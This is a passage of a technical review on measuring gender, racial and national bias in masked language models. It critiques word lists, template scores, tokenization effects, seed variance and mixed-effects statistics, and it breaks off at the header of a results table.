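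Lists can also fail to separate the groups. Two published surname lists, one for Black and one for white Americans, both included "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno calculated a direction in vector space from each pair of lists, ranked the vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The career and family lists scored 0.93, but the surname lists scored only 0.05, so a gap between those surnames could hardly show anything about race.

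### Six lists of words for women

To show how much the choice of list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography. They then measured the cosine similarity between each of six published lists of female words and the unpleasant words.

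The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar would find either no significant difference between the genres or a large one. A much larger embedding, trained on Google News, showed similar variation.

Some of this variation arises because the lists define different things. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) prints all six lists. One consists of everyday words such as "woman", "she" and "girls". Another includes "empress", "duchess" and "witch". A third contains no words for women, only stereotypically female roles and jobs such as "nanny", "nurse" and "housekeeper", so its score describes attitudes to those jobs. Still, a scholar searching the literature for a female word list could easily pick any of the six.

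Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced Antoniak and Mimno's study. They had to rewrite the code, which was not public, and again found that the scores varied greatly between lists for the same group. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that a single direction in vector space captures the contrast between two lists less well when the lists are similar. The reproduction confirmed this for Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but not for either set of book reviews.

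All of these tests used embeddings with one fixed vector per word. Antoniak and Mimno believe their results should extend to models such as BERT, but they did not test this. Template scores also depend on word lists, so they have the same problem with poorly defined lists. Using "mom" to represent housework, for example, works no better in a template than in an embedding. But the size of the variation found in embeddings does not apply to template scores, because cosines and masked-word probabilities respond differently to a change of words.

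### The LPBS with short and long lists

*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) compares three versions of the WEAT word lists on BERT. The full version uses the original lists. The reduced version keeps only the original words that BERT's vocabulary contains as single tokens. The simplified version uses the shorter lists that Kurita and colleagues made for their LPBS experiments, where, for example, "flower", "flowers", "insect" and "insects" replace the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects.

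They calculated the score for a trait word from the summed probabilities of all the words in each group:

$$\mathrm{LPBS} = \log\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)}{\sum_{x \in X} P_{\text{prior}}(x)} - \log\frac{\sum_{y \in Y} P(y)}{\sum_{y \in Y} P_{\text{prior}}(y)}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the lists for the two groups. Because the formula adds probabilities before taking the logarithm, the most common words dominate. If a list contains "he" with a probability of 0.30 and a hundred names with 0.0001 each, the names contribute only 0.01 to a sum of 0.31.

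These are the effect sizes, next to those of Kurita and colleagues as Husse and Spitz cite them:

| Test | Kurita and colleagues | Simplified | Reduced | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Male and female, career and family | 1.12 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
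| Male and female, typically male and typically female jobs | – | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

As the word lists get longer, the effect almost disappears for flowers and insects, nearly doubles for career and family, and hardly changes for typically male and female jobs. Because longer lists do not shift the score in a consistent direction, no general correction for length could make results from different lists comparable.

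The first two columns of figures use the same group words, so those words can't explain the drop from 0.87 to 0.41 for flowers and insects. One cause is the form of the trait words. Husse and Spitz turned nouns into adjectives where they could and dropped the rest, because "The spider is lovable" is a normal sentence and "The spider is love" is not. These more grammatical sentences lowered the score. When they kept the nouns, the score was 0.63, which is still 0.24 below the published figure. In the test of European American and African American, the same switch made almost no difference (0.93 with nouns, 0.91 with adjectives).

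The test of flowers and insects is a useful check on the method because nearly everyone agrees that flowers are more pleasant. BERT seems to have learned this too, since Husse and Spitz found an effect size of 1.08 when they compared its word vectors by cosine similarity. An LPBS of 0.09 on the full lists is therefore more likely a failure of the measure than a sign that BERT lacks this association.

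Husse and Spitz conclude that the LPBS works only with simplified lists, whose meaning they consider doubtful, and that cosine measures are more robust. Delobelle and colleagues, by contrast, advise against embedding-based scores, but they looked at different weaknesses and did not examine long lists of rare words, on which cosine scores performed better.

### Names or group terms

In the career and family test, the simplified list contains "he", "men", "boys" and their female counterparts, whereas the longer original list consists of first names such as "John" and "Amy". All of these names are in BERT's vocabulary, so the reduced and full versions give the same score.

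Husse and Spitz therefore compared names directly with group terms, such as "man", "brother" and "she" for gender or "African American" for race. The last two rows of the table compare European American men with African American women on stereotyped traits such as "rich" and "loud". The final row uses only traits that people associate with the combination of race and gender:

| LPBS test on BERT | Names | Group terms |
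|---|---|---|
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Male and female, career and family | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Male and female, typically male and typically female jobs | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Race and gender combined, all stereotyped traits | 0.36 | −0.76 |
| Race and gender combined, traits of the combination only | 0.57 | −0.58 |

In the last two rows, the names show the stereotyped association and the group terms show the reverse. Husse and Spitz do not explain why. The group terms in these rows are phrases such as "Kenyan American female". The model has to predict these phrases across several masks, and they probably appear rarely in its training text.

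Names have the advantage of appearing in ordinary sentences, but they also carry information about age, religion and ethnic background. Husse and Spitz point out that many names on the standard lists are old-fashioned. The names in the career test are mostly European American, so the test compares white men with white women, although researchers usually report the result as one about gender. Group terms name the group directly, but writers use them mainly when the group is the topic. A journalist seldom calls someone a "European American man" unless race matters to the story.

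Husse and Spitz recommend group terms for gender, arguing that they work about as well as names and introduce fewer other differences. For race, they recommend names, because good single-word terms are lacking. The advice for gender fits the result for jobs but not the result for career and family, where switching to group terms removes more than half of the effect. As shown earlier, DisCo also gives very different scores with names and with gendered nouns.

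The English pronoun lists "he, him, his" and "she, her, hers" do not match word for word, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". A template that needs a possessive before a noun, such as "This is [MASK] office", accepts "his" and "her" but not "hers". Comparing whole lists in one template therefore mixes grammatical differences with differences between the groups.

### Rare words and words in several pieces

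Apart from the names in the career test, every list that Husse and Spitz restricted to BERT's vocabulary lost at least a third of its words. The lists that compared names of European American men with those of African American women lost every word. Restricting a list this way favors common names, because a vocabulary is built from frequent words. A test of bias against a minority then leaves out most of the names that distinguish that group.

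If the rare words are kept, the model may assign them probabilities so small that a computer rounds them to zero, and calculating the LPBS then requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. When Husse and Spitz replaced the templates with sentences from Reddit, they obtained LPBS results for only three of their eight tests. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities would avoid the rounding, but the words would still be too rare in the training data for the model to predict them accurately.

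To score a word that the vocabulary splits, Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, insert one mask for each piece and multiply the probabilities of the pieces. For a word $w$ with pieces $w_1, \dots, w_k$, this gives

$$P(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(w_i \mid \text{all } k \text{ pieces masked})$$

Masking all the pieces of a word at once avoids the inflated scores that Kauf and Ivanova found when some pieces stay visible, but the product of the pieces' probabilities is still not the probability of the word. Suppose only "Anabel" and "Isadora" fit a gap, each is equally likely, and the vocabulary splits "Anabel" into "Ana" and "##bel" and "Isadora" into "Isa" and "##dora". The model gives each piece a probability of 0.5 at its mask, so the product for each name is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The other half of the probability goes to "Anadora" and "Isabel", although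 neither fits the sentence.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces also exaggerates the corrected score of a word with many pieces. If a trait word raises the probability of every piece by 20%, the corrected ratio is 1.2 for a word of one piece but $1.2^3$, or 1.73, for a word of three. When one group's names have more pieces than the other's, part of the gap between the groups can come from this difference. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the number of pieces removes the effect of length in this example. However, the model's input still differs between short and long words, because the number of masks indicates how many pieces the missing word has.

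### More than two groups

For nationality or religion, researchers can use the categorical bias score introduced earlier, the variance of the corrected log probabilities over all the groups. Ahn and Oh average this variance over a set of templates $T$ and a set of trait words $A$, with $N$ as the set of group words:

$$\mathrm{CBS} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|A|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{a \in A}\operatorname{Var}_{n \in N}\left(\log\frac{P(n \mid t, a)}{P_{\text{prior}}(n \mid t)}\right)$$

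The score is zero if, for each trait word, the probabilities of all groups change by the same factor. Ahn and Oh tested BERT models for six languages with up to ten templates, 30 countries and 70 social positions, such as "professor" and "refugee". The associations differed between languages. For example, in "A person from [MASK] is an enemy", the country with the highest corrected probability was America in English and German but Japan in Korean. Ahn and Oh connect the Korean result with Japan's past occupation of Korea. The English result is harder to read as hostility because so much of the training text comes from Americans. It may instead reflect reports about America's enemies.

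The variance shows neither which groups the model favours nor the pattern of the differences. If a trait word is ten times as strongly associated with one country as with each of the other 29, the score is 0.17. The score is also 0.17 if the word is 2.3 times as strongly associated with each of 15 countries as with each of the other 15. These are very different results, so the score should be reported with a list of the groups at the top and bottom. Ahn and Oh also note that their methods for reducing the score may put a different country first.

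To test whether their results depended on the chosen words, they added five trait words and five countries. These are the scores of the models before any alignment with English:

| Language | Original lists | Five more trait words | Five more countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.60 | 5.27 | 6.73 |
| Spanish | 10.60 | 10.27 | 33.21 |
| Korean | 7.00 | 6.90 | 7.93 |
| Turkish | 3.74 | 3.77 | 5.67 |
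| Chinese | 44.42 | 43.99 | 70.36 |

Changing the trait words altered the scores only slightly, but adding five countries tripled the Spanish score and raised the Chinese one by more than half. Ahn and Oh describe these changes as slight. For the Spanish variance to rise so far, the corrected probabilities of the new countries must have typically differed from the average of the other 30 by a factor of 400,000 or more. An ordinary stereotype is unlikely to produce so large a difference. More plausibly, the vocabulary splits the names of some of these countries into several pieces, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces magnifies the differences.

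The same cause may explain some scores of multilingual BERT, a single model for many languages. It scored 0.66 in English but 392.9 in Korean, while the monolingual Korean model scored 15.3. Ahn and Oh attribute the high values to the small amount of training text in some languages, but multilingual BERT also scored 208.3 in Chinese, which has plenty of text. If these scores were comparable measures of prejudice, the same model would be hundreds of times as prejudiced in Korean as in English.

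Comparisons between models were more stable than the scores themselves. Ahn and Oh's method for reducing bias, which aligned each model with the English one, lowered the score in all five languages with the original lists and with every extension of them, 20 comparisons in all. A fixed list can therefore be enough to show whether a change to a model lowers its score, even if the size of the score depends on the list.

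### Pronouns beyond "he" and "she"

Antoniak and Mimno criticise the standard gender lists for reducing gender to a binary. The score leaves out people who use "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". A model could give "they" almost no probability for any profession and still have an LPBS of zero, as long as it treated "he" and "she" alike.

Adding "they" to the pronoun list also requires a template that suits it. "They" is ungrammatical in "[MASK] is a doctor", so a low probability mostly reflects grammar. Changing "is" to "are" only for "they" would mean comparing different templates, and small changes of wording can reverse a result. A verb that does not change with the subject, as in "[MASK] worked as a doctor", avoids both problems. The prior is still a difficulty because "they" would refer to one person in "[MASK] worked as a [MASK]", but in most of the model's training data it refers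 to several people.

Newer pronouns have the problems of both rare words and split words. A low score for "xe" may mean only that the word was very rare in the training data, but that rarity is a reason to expect poor results for people who use the pronoun. Dividing by the prior removes this general disadvantage and leaves only the differences between professions, so for these pronouns the raw probability is at least as informative as the corrected one.

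### Languages in which professions have gender

In German, a male teacher is a "Lehrer" and a female teacher a "Lehrerin". A template such as "[MASK] ist Lehrerin" therefore tests whether the model matches the feminine noun with "sie" (she). This explains why every title ending in "-in" leaned female in the German results of Marion Bartl and colleagues (2020), mentioned earlier. The large gap that the English method produces for these titles reflects grammar rather than social bias.

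In German, matching each pronoun with its own form of the noun can hide a model's stereotypes. A researcher would compare the probability of "er" (he) in "[MASK] ist Pilot" with that of "sie" (she) in "[MASK] ist Pilotin". Both could be high for every profession because the noun's gender indicates the pronoun, and the score would then be close to zero even for a model with strong stereotypes.

Masking the profession and keeping the pronoun works better. Suppose "Pilot" has a probability of 0.002 after "Er ist" and "Pilotin" 0.0002 after "Sie ist", while "Lehrer" has 0.010 and "Lehrerin" 0.005. The male form is ten times as likely as the female form for pilots but only twice as likely for teachers, so the model associates flying with men five times as strongly as it does teaching. Comparing professions removes any general advantage of the male forms. However, the female forms are longer, and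 the tokenizer is more likely to split them.

Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, tried to avoid both templates and word lists in the language under test. They use English gender words to find sentences about men and about women in collections of translated text, such as TED talks. They then score the translations with AULA, the attention-weighted sentence score described earlier, and compare each sentence about men with each sentence about women, giving more weight to similar pairs. The result is the percentage of comparisons in which the sentence about men scores higher. On the TED talks, it was between 51.4% and 55.7% in eight languages. But the sentences in a pair have different content, so a result above 50% can also come from what the speakers say about men and women.

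For Japanese and Russian, Kaneko and colleagues also had native speakers translate 262 gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, and they built templates from five pairs of group words and a list of occupations. These are the percentages for each model:

| Model | Translated sentence pairs | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, base, subword tokens | 52.67 | 88.31 |
| Japanese, large, subword tokens | 56.87 | 82.13 |
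| Japanese, base, single characters | 48.47 | 64.63 |
| Japanese, large, single characters | 55.73 | 45.40 |
| Russian, Wikipedia and news | 46.95 | 34.87 |
| Russian, subtitles and social media | 48.85 | 63.51 |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that templates overestimate bias because they are artificial. But the two columns probably measure different things. Each translated pair has a stereotypical and a less stereotypical version, whereas the occupations came from Wikipedia and nobody had sorted them by stereotype, so the template score seems to be the share of cases in which the male sentence scored higher. A score of 88% could arise because male words score higher in general, as "hij" does in the Dutch model RobBERT. Grammatical gender may affect the Russian results, but it cannot explain the Japanese ones, because Japanese does not have it.

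Results from the Japanese models also suggest that how text is split into tokens has a large influence. Models that used single characters instead of subword tokens had template scores 24 points lower at the base size and 37 points lower at the large size. On the translated pairs, the differences were only 4 and 1 points. Each model was trained separately, so tokenization may not be the only cause.

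Machine translation of the test sentences was also unreliable. It lowered the large character model's score from 55.73 to 45.80, and Kaneko and colleagues found that the translation program sometimes produced gender-biased sentences. Replacing English names with common Japanese or Russian ones had less effect, changing the score by at most 2.29 points, a net change in six of the 262 pairs. But many of the pairs may contain no name, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the choice of names is unimportant.

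### When a few pronouns are enough

Research on hate speech provides stronger evidence that a short list can work. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied programs that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. To find individual predictions that depend on the group a comment mentions, they estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction and checked whether the words for the group had a large influence.

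They tested these estimates against a direct measure of unfairness. For gender, they swapped the female and male words in a comment and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label changed. A method works well if the swap changes the probability most in the comments where the method estimates that gender words have the most influence.

Wang and colleagues first ran their gender analysis with a list of 222 words for each gender, then repeated it with only "he", "his" and "him" for men and "she" and "her" for women. The short list worked almost as well as the full one for identifying unfair predictions. When used to train models to rely less on gender, it reduced bias slightly less than the full list did. The researchers find this reassuring because nobody can list every word that reveals a person's gender.

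Wang and colleagues use the word list to find gender words in comments that people have already written, and pronouns are likely to be among the most common of these. In a template, by contrast, the list determines which words the researcher inserts or compares, so it defines the groups. Their study also concerns which predictions are more unfair than others, and a short list can rank predictions correctly even if it misjudges how unfair they are. They still used all 222 words per gender to measure the unfairness itself. The result supports using a short list to find suspicious predictions, but it does not show that five pronouns would give the same bias score.

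For template scores, the closest equivalent is Husse and Spitz's test of typically male and female jobs. Its effect size stayed between 0.87 and 0.99 with the simplified, reduced and full lists and with group terms, so a researcher who had used only a few pronouns and nouns would have reached the same conclusion. The effect size for career and family ranged from 0.38 to 1.00, although that test also concerns gender and work and uses the same model. A stable result on one test therefore doesn't show that the other is stable. A researcher can find out only by scoring each test with several lists and publishing the results for each word.

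## Separating a group gap from chance variation

A masked language model produces the same probabilities every time it is given the same sentence, so chance variation in a gap comes from choices that could have been different. The researcher could have used other templates and adjectives. The engineers could have trained the network for a different number of steps or from a different random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training text. A copy of the network saved at a particular step is called a checkpoint.

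| What could have been different | How to measure its effect | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Score the same words in many templates | The gap holds for this kind of sentence in general |
| Trait words | Score many words for the same idea | The gap concerns careers or kindness, not a few odd words |
| Random seed | Train the model again from other seeds | The gap comes from the model's design and training text |
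| Checkpoint | Score copies saved late in training | The gap does not depend on when training stopped |

A company that only wants to know about the version of BERT it downloaded can ignore the last two rows, but a researcher who attributes a gap to BERT's design or to Wikipedia needs to consider them.

### Training the same model again

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained BERT Base five times, changing only the random seed. The five models averaged 57.1% on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the sentence pairs had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.3 points, so a new seed seems to shift many pairs in the same direction. On the 105 pairs about religion, the average was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. StereoSet scores varied less, averaging 57.4% with a standard deviation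 of 0.7 points.

The five models performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning, their accuracy in sentiment analysis averaged 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy that two models differ in their bias scores. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the checkpoint they tested.

Differences between seeds can also exceed the differences researchers want to study. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), five BERT models that differed only in their seed spanned 3.35 points on StereoSet's combined icat score. The top six models on the public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, although they differed in design, size and training data.

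Few researchers can afford to train a model many times. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore released 25 versions of BERT Base with different seeds, each of which had taken about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They also published a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for calculating the uncertainty of an average score:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
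2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Average the score over the drawn seeds and examples.
4. Repeat this many times and see how much the averages vary.

The result accounts for variation from both the choice of seeds and the choice of test sentences. To test a method for reducing bias, researchers pair each seed's scores from before and after the change, so that differences between seeds do not hide the effect.

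Sellam and colleagues applied their models to coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. They fine-tuned each model five times and averaged its five bias scores. These averages were 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. When they drew sets of five runs regardless of seed, the averages were 0.45 ± 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from the original training rather than fine-tuning.

### Scores that keep moving during training

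In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) tracked template scores through training. They put 923 professions into "[MASK] is a [PROFESSION]" and calculated the ratio of "he" to "she" for each. They did this for 62 checkpoints from one RoBERTa run and 29 from each of five BERT runs.

RoBERTa's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the hidden words, had levelled off after about 50,000 of its million training steps. Tang and Jiang looked only at checkpoints from step 500,000 onwards, but the pronoun ratios were still changing. For each profession, Tang and Jiang divided the standard deviation of the ratio by its mean, and got results from 0.21 for the steadiest profession to 0.95 for the least steady. If a ratio averages 2, these values correspond to standard deviations of 0.42 and 1.9. With the larger deviation,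 the least steady profession could lean clearly towards men at one checkpoint and towards women at another.

Tang and Jiang found no good way to predict which professions are unstable. The ratio varied about as much when the two pronouns took up most of the probability as when they took up little. The profession's frequency in books hardly mattered either. This second result is weaker because they took the frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books rather than from BookCorpus, which BERT and RoBERTa were trained on.

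The five BERT runs also differed in their scores for individual professions. Tang and Jiang averaged each profession's ratio over the late checkpoints of a run, then compared the runs in pairs. The correlations were around 0.60, so one run's scores account for only about 36% of the variation in another's. Averaging over checkpoints had already removed much of the variation within each run, so the remaining differences come mainly from the seed. The correlations use raw ratios rather than their logarithms, so a few professions with very high ratios may have had a large influence.

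The raw ratios fluctuated about equally in all seeds, but dividing them by the prior made the amount of fluctuation differ noticeably between seeds. Tang and Jiang attribute this to the prior, which they had estimated from a single template. Since all 923 professions share this prior, its fluctuations can change how many appear to lean male, but not their order at any one checkpoint.

### A mixed-effects model of the gap

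Shrestha and colleagues deal with templates and trait words by fitting one statistical model to all the sentences. Their method has six steps:

1. Put words from 94 pairs of group words, such as "father" and "mother", into six templates with each trait word.
2. For each sentence, calculate the logarithm of the group word's probability divided by its prior.
3. Weight each sentence by one divided by its pseudo-perplexity, so that natural sentences count for more. A sentence with a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 gets 7.7 times the weight of one with 13.8.
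4. Fit a linear mixed-effects model, with gender as a fixed effect and the template and trait word as random effects.
5. Test whether the gap between male and female words differs significantly from zero.
6. Calculate the effect size, R², which is the share of the variation in scores that gender explains.

A fixed effect is a difference that the researcher wants to estimate. A random effect is an adjustment for items that stand for a larger population, such as six templates out of all the possible ones. For a sentence $i$ with template $t$ and trait word $w$, the model is

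$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g_i + u_t + v_w + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for a male group word and 0 for a female one, so $\beta_1$ is the gap. The term $u_t$ raises or lowers all the scores for template $t$, $v_w$ does the same for trait word $w$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. Shrestha and colleagues call a language model unbiased if the gap is not significant or if R² is below 0.01.

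They first applied the method to two earlier studies of BERT Base. One, by Marion Bartl and colleagues, used 20 professions with about as many men as women, 20 with mostly women and 20 with mostly men. The other, by Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček, used 104 gender-neutral nouns such as "chef" and "customer". A positive gap favours male words:

| Words | Original gap | Gap with the new method | R² |
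|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced professions | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Mostly female professions | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Mostly male professions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The gap for mostly female professions shrank by 30%, although Shrestha and colleagues describe the new gaps as close to the old ones. The weights are the most likely reason for the decrease, because random effects of this kind barely change the average when each template contains equal numbers of male and female words.

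From the R² of 0.06, they conclude that the bias in the 104 nouns is small. Yet the gap is almost the same as for the balanced professions, where R² is twice as high. The formula for R² explains the difference. Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*, the software that Shrestha and colleagues used, define it as the variance that the predictor explains divided by the total variance. With equal numbers of male and female sentences, this is

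$$R^2 = \frac{\beta_1^2/4}{\beta_1^2/4 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where the other terms are the variances of the templates, the trait words and the remainder. Solving for the total gives a standard deviation of about 0.57 for the balanced professions and 0.82 for the nouns. The nouns have a lower R² because their scores are more spread out. In both cases, the typical corrected ratio of male to female words is about 1.5. R² shows how well gender predicts the score of a single sentence, while the gap shows how much the probabilities differ.

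### Seven models and newer pronouns

The main experiment covered nine groups of positive traits in seven models. The table gives the gaps for three of these groups and the highest R² for any of the nine. The last column compares male words with the newer pronouns "co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze" on empathy, and a positive number there favours the male words:

| Model | Empathy | Serenity | Extroversion | Highest R² | Male words against newer pronouns |
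|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.28 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa Base | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.020 | 1.55 |
| ALBERT Base | −0.19 | −0.47 | −0.26 | 0.002 | 8.11 |
| DistilBERT | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.25 | 0.037 | 0.46 |
| BERT Large | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.041 | 1.46 |
| RoBERTa Large | −0.70 | −1.08 | −0.86 | 0.127 | 0.63 |
| ALBERT Large | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.38 | 0.004 | 3.75 |

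BERT Large associates these traits more with men, and RoBERTa Large more with women. Shrestha and colleagues call RoBERTa Large the most biased model and say both versions of ALBERT are unbiased between men and women.

The verdict on ALBERT depends on using R². For serenity, ALBERT Base has a significant gap of −0.47, larger than DistilBERT's −0.36, but only DistilBERT counts as biased. The same calculation as above gives a standard deviation of about 1 for DistilBERT's scores and about 5 for ALBERT's, which in natural logarithms is a factor of about 150. ALBERT passes the test because its scores vary so much that gender explains little of the variation, not because it treats men and women more equally.

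ALBERT also has by far the largest gaps for the newer pronouns. A gap of 8.11 means that, after correction for the prior, male words are more than 3,000 times as probable as the pronoun. Shrestha and colleagues point out that the training data probably contained few examples of these pronouns. The prior may also add to the gap. When the trait is masked too, the sentence need not be about a person, and "co" or "vi" could be part of a name or an abbreviation. Once "compassionate" fills the second blank, the first word almost certainly refers to a person, which favours both "father" and "mother". The gap shows that ALBERT does not treat these pronouns as words for people, but it is weak evidence of how ALBERT associates compassion with gender.

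Shrestha and colleagues ran an additional test on RoBERTa Large, in which they added the opposites of the positive traits, such as "timid" and "silent" for extroversion, and reversed the sign of their scores. If the model associated women with extroversion, the new words should have confirmed it. Instead, the gap for extroversion shrank from −0.76 to −0.07 and the one for serenity from −1.00 to −0.08. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the negative sentences had more influence because they were more natural to the model. But the negative words could cancel the gap only if they favoured women too. RoBERTa Large therefore seems to make female words more probable after almost any adjective, much as BERT did for "he" in the experiment by Kurita and colleagues. This general shift looked like a favourable view of women because the original test used only positive trait words.

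### When the gap differs between templates

The published formula for the mixed-effects model, in the notation of the statistical software, is "gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait_words)". Each "1" stands for a random intercept, which adjusts the general level of the scores for a template or trait word. The formula has no term for a gender gap that differs from one template to another. Shrestha and colleagues do not discuss the consequences, so the argument here is not theirs, and the numbers in this example are invented:

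| Template | Male words | Female words | General level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The random intercepts account for the general levels of 2.0 and 0.5. The model then estimates a single gap for both templates, the average of +0.2, which is 0.8 too low for template A and 0.8 too high for template B. This error becomes part of $\varepsilon_i$. The model assumes $\varepsilon_i$ is independent across sentences, but this part of it is the same for every male sentence in template A, however many there are.

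Suppose that each template has 1,000 sentences for each gender and that the scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. The model then estimates a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.034, which is highly significant. But for a claim about templates in general, we have only two observations, the template gaps of +1.0 and −0.6. Their average has a standard error of 0.8, so the data do not show whether the gap is positive. Adding more adjectives or group words would shrink the first standard error towards zero without adding information about a third template.

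A random slope solves this by giving each template a gap of its own:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + u_t + v_w + (\beta_1 + s_t + r_w)\,g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average gap, and $s_t$ and $r_w$ are the amounts by which the gaps for template $t$ and trait word $w$ depart from it. In the example, the estimate of $\beta_1$ is still about 0.2, with $s_t$ close to +0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, but its standard error now reflects how much the gap differs between the templates. In the software's notation, "(1 | template)" becomes "(1 + gender | template)".

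In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recommend including every random effect that an experiment's design justifies. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* simulates a more complicated design in which the tested effect did not exist. With random intercepts alone, the false-positive rate rose from 6.9% to 19.7% as the number of repeated measurements went from 4 to 16. With all the random slopes included, it stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%. A template study can have thousands of sentences per template, so without those slopes its false-positive rate could be much higher.

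BERT Large's published empathy gap across all six templates is 0.99 and counts as significant, but the gap varies widely between templates. As described earlier, it was 2.49 in the two plain templates and 0.07 in the four that contain the word "personality". A rough check is to give each plain template a gap of 2.49 and each of the others 0.07, which produces an average of 0.88 with a standard error of 0.51. That average is 1.7 standard errors from zero, and with six templates it would have to be about 2.6 to be significant. The data support a gap in plain statements such as "my mother is cautious" but not in sentences about character in general.

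The same problem applies to the group words. The test for empathy used about 17,500 sentences but only 94 pairs of group words, and the formula has no random effect for these pairs. When Shrestha and colleagues used only seven common pairs, BERT Large's empathy gap fell from 0.99 to 0.39.

Random slopes have two drawbacks. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that random intercepts alone can produce too many false positives, but they argue that including every possible term makes real effects harder to detect. Six templates are also too few for a good estimate of how much the gap varies, and Stoffel and colleagues warn that variance estimates can be somewhat too high when a random effect has few levels. More templates would help with both problems. If the templates fall into obvious kinds, as they do here, the researcher can also estimate a separate gap for each kind. Johnson's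 (2014) *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* shows how to calculate R², the effect size, with random slopes.

Leaving out a random effect can also hide a difference. Shrestha and colleagues applied their method to RoBERTa's scores on CrowS-Pairs and found no significant difference between the more and less stereotypical sentences in any of the nine categories. Their formula grouped the sentences by length but not by pair. Pseudo-likelihoods vary so much between unrelated sentences that this variation hides the small differences within pairs. A simple count within pairs does show a difference. RoBERTa gave the more stereotypical sentence the higher score in 64% of the 516 pairs about race, which is more than six standard errors above 50%. Chance does not explain this preference, although the control experiments on sentence pairs showed that such a preference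 need not be a stereotype.

### Testing the measures on a known bias

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing, and nobody knows BERT's true bias, so some researchers have trained models on text whose bias they set themselves. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), Schröder, Schulz and colleagues assigned each of 258 occupations a probability of being male, for example 60% for "nurse". They put the occupations into 30 templates, chose "he" or "she" according to these probabilities, and trained BERT to predict the pronouns. They repeated this with different settings to get 330 models.

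The WEAT score for single words had an average R² of about 0.4 with the probabilities in the training text, and another cosine measure had only about 0.1. The pronoun probabilities at a mask followed the training text much more closely. But the comparison favours these probabilities, because the models were trained to predict pronouns at a mask, and Schröder and colleagues also planned to use only models whose pronoun probabilities reached an R² of 0.7.

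The same team extended the design in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), which covers gender, four religions and five ethnic groups. They used 165 templates for training and 113 for testing. For each occupation, they measured how unequal the groups' probabilities were in the training text and in the model's predictions. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67. SEAT also reached 0.64 for gender, although it compares vectors. The other cosine measures reached only 0.17 for ethnicity and −0.10 for religion.

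Across five models trained on the same bias, the masked-word probabilities differed less than any of the cosine scores did, and the SEAT scores often changed sign. SEAT can therefore be a poor basis for comparing models even though it can rank occupations fairly well within one model. The number of templates also mattered. The ranking of groups was statistically reliable for gender, with 82 test templates, but not for religion, with 34, or ethnicity, with 53.

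A third experiment seems to contradict these results. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, took ordinary sentences that mention only men or only women and mixed them in 11 proportions, from all female to all male. They trained a version of BERT and one of ALBERT on each mixture. They then checked how well five bias scores followed the share of male sentences:

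| Measure | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
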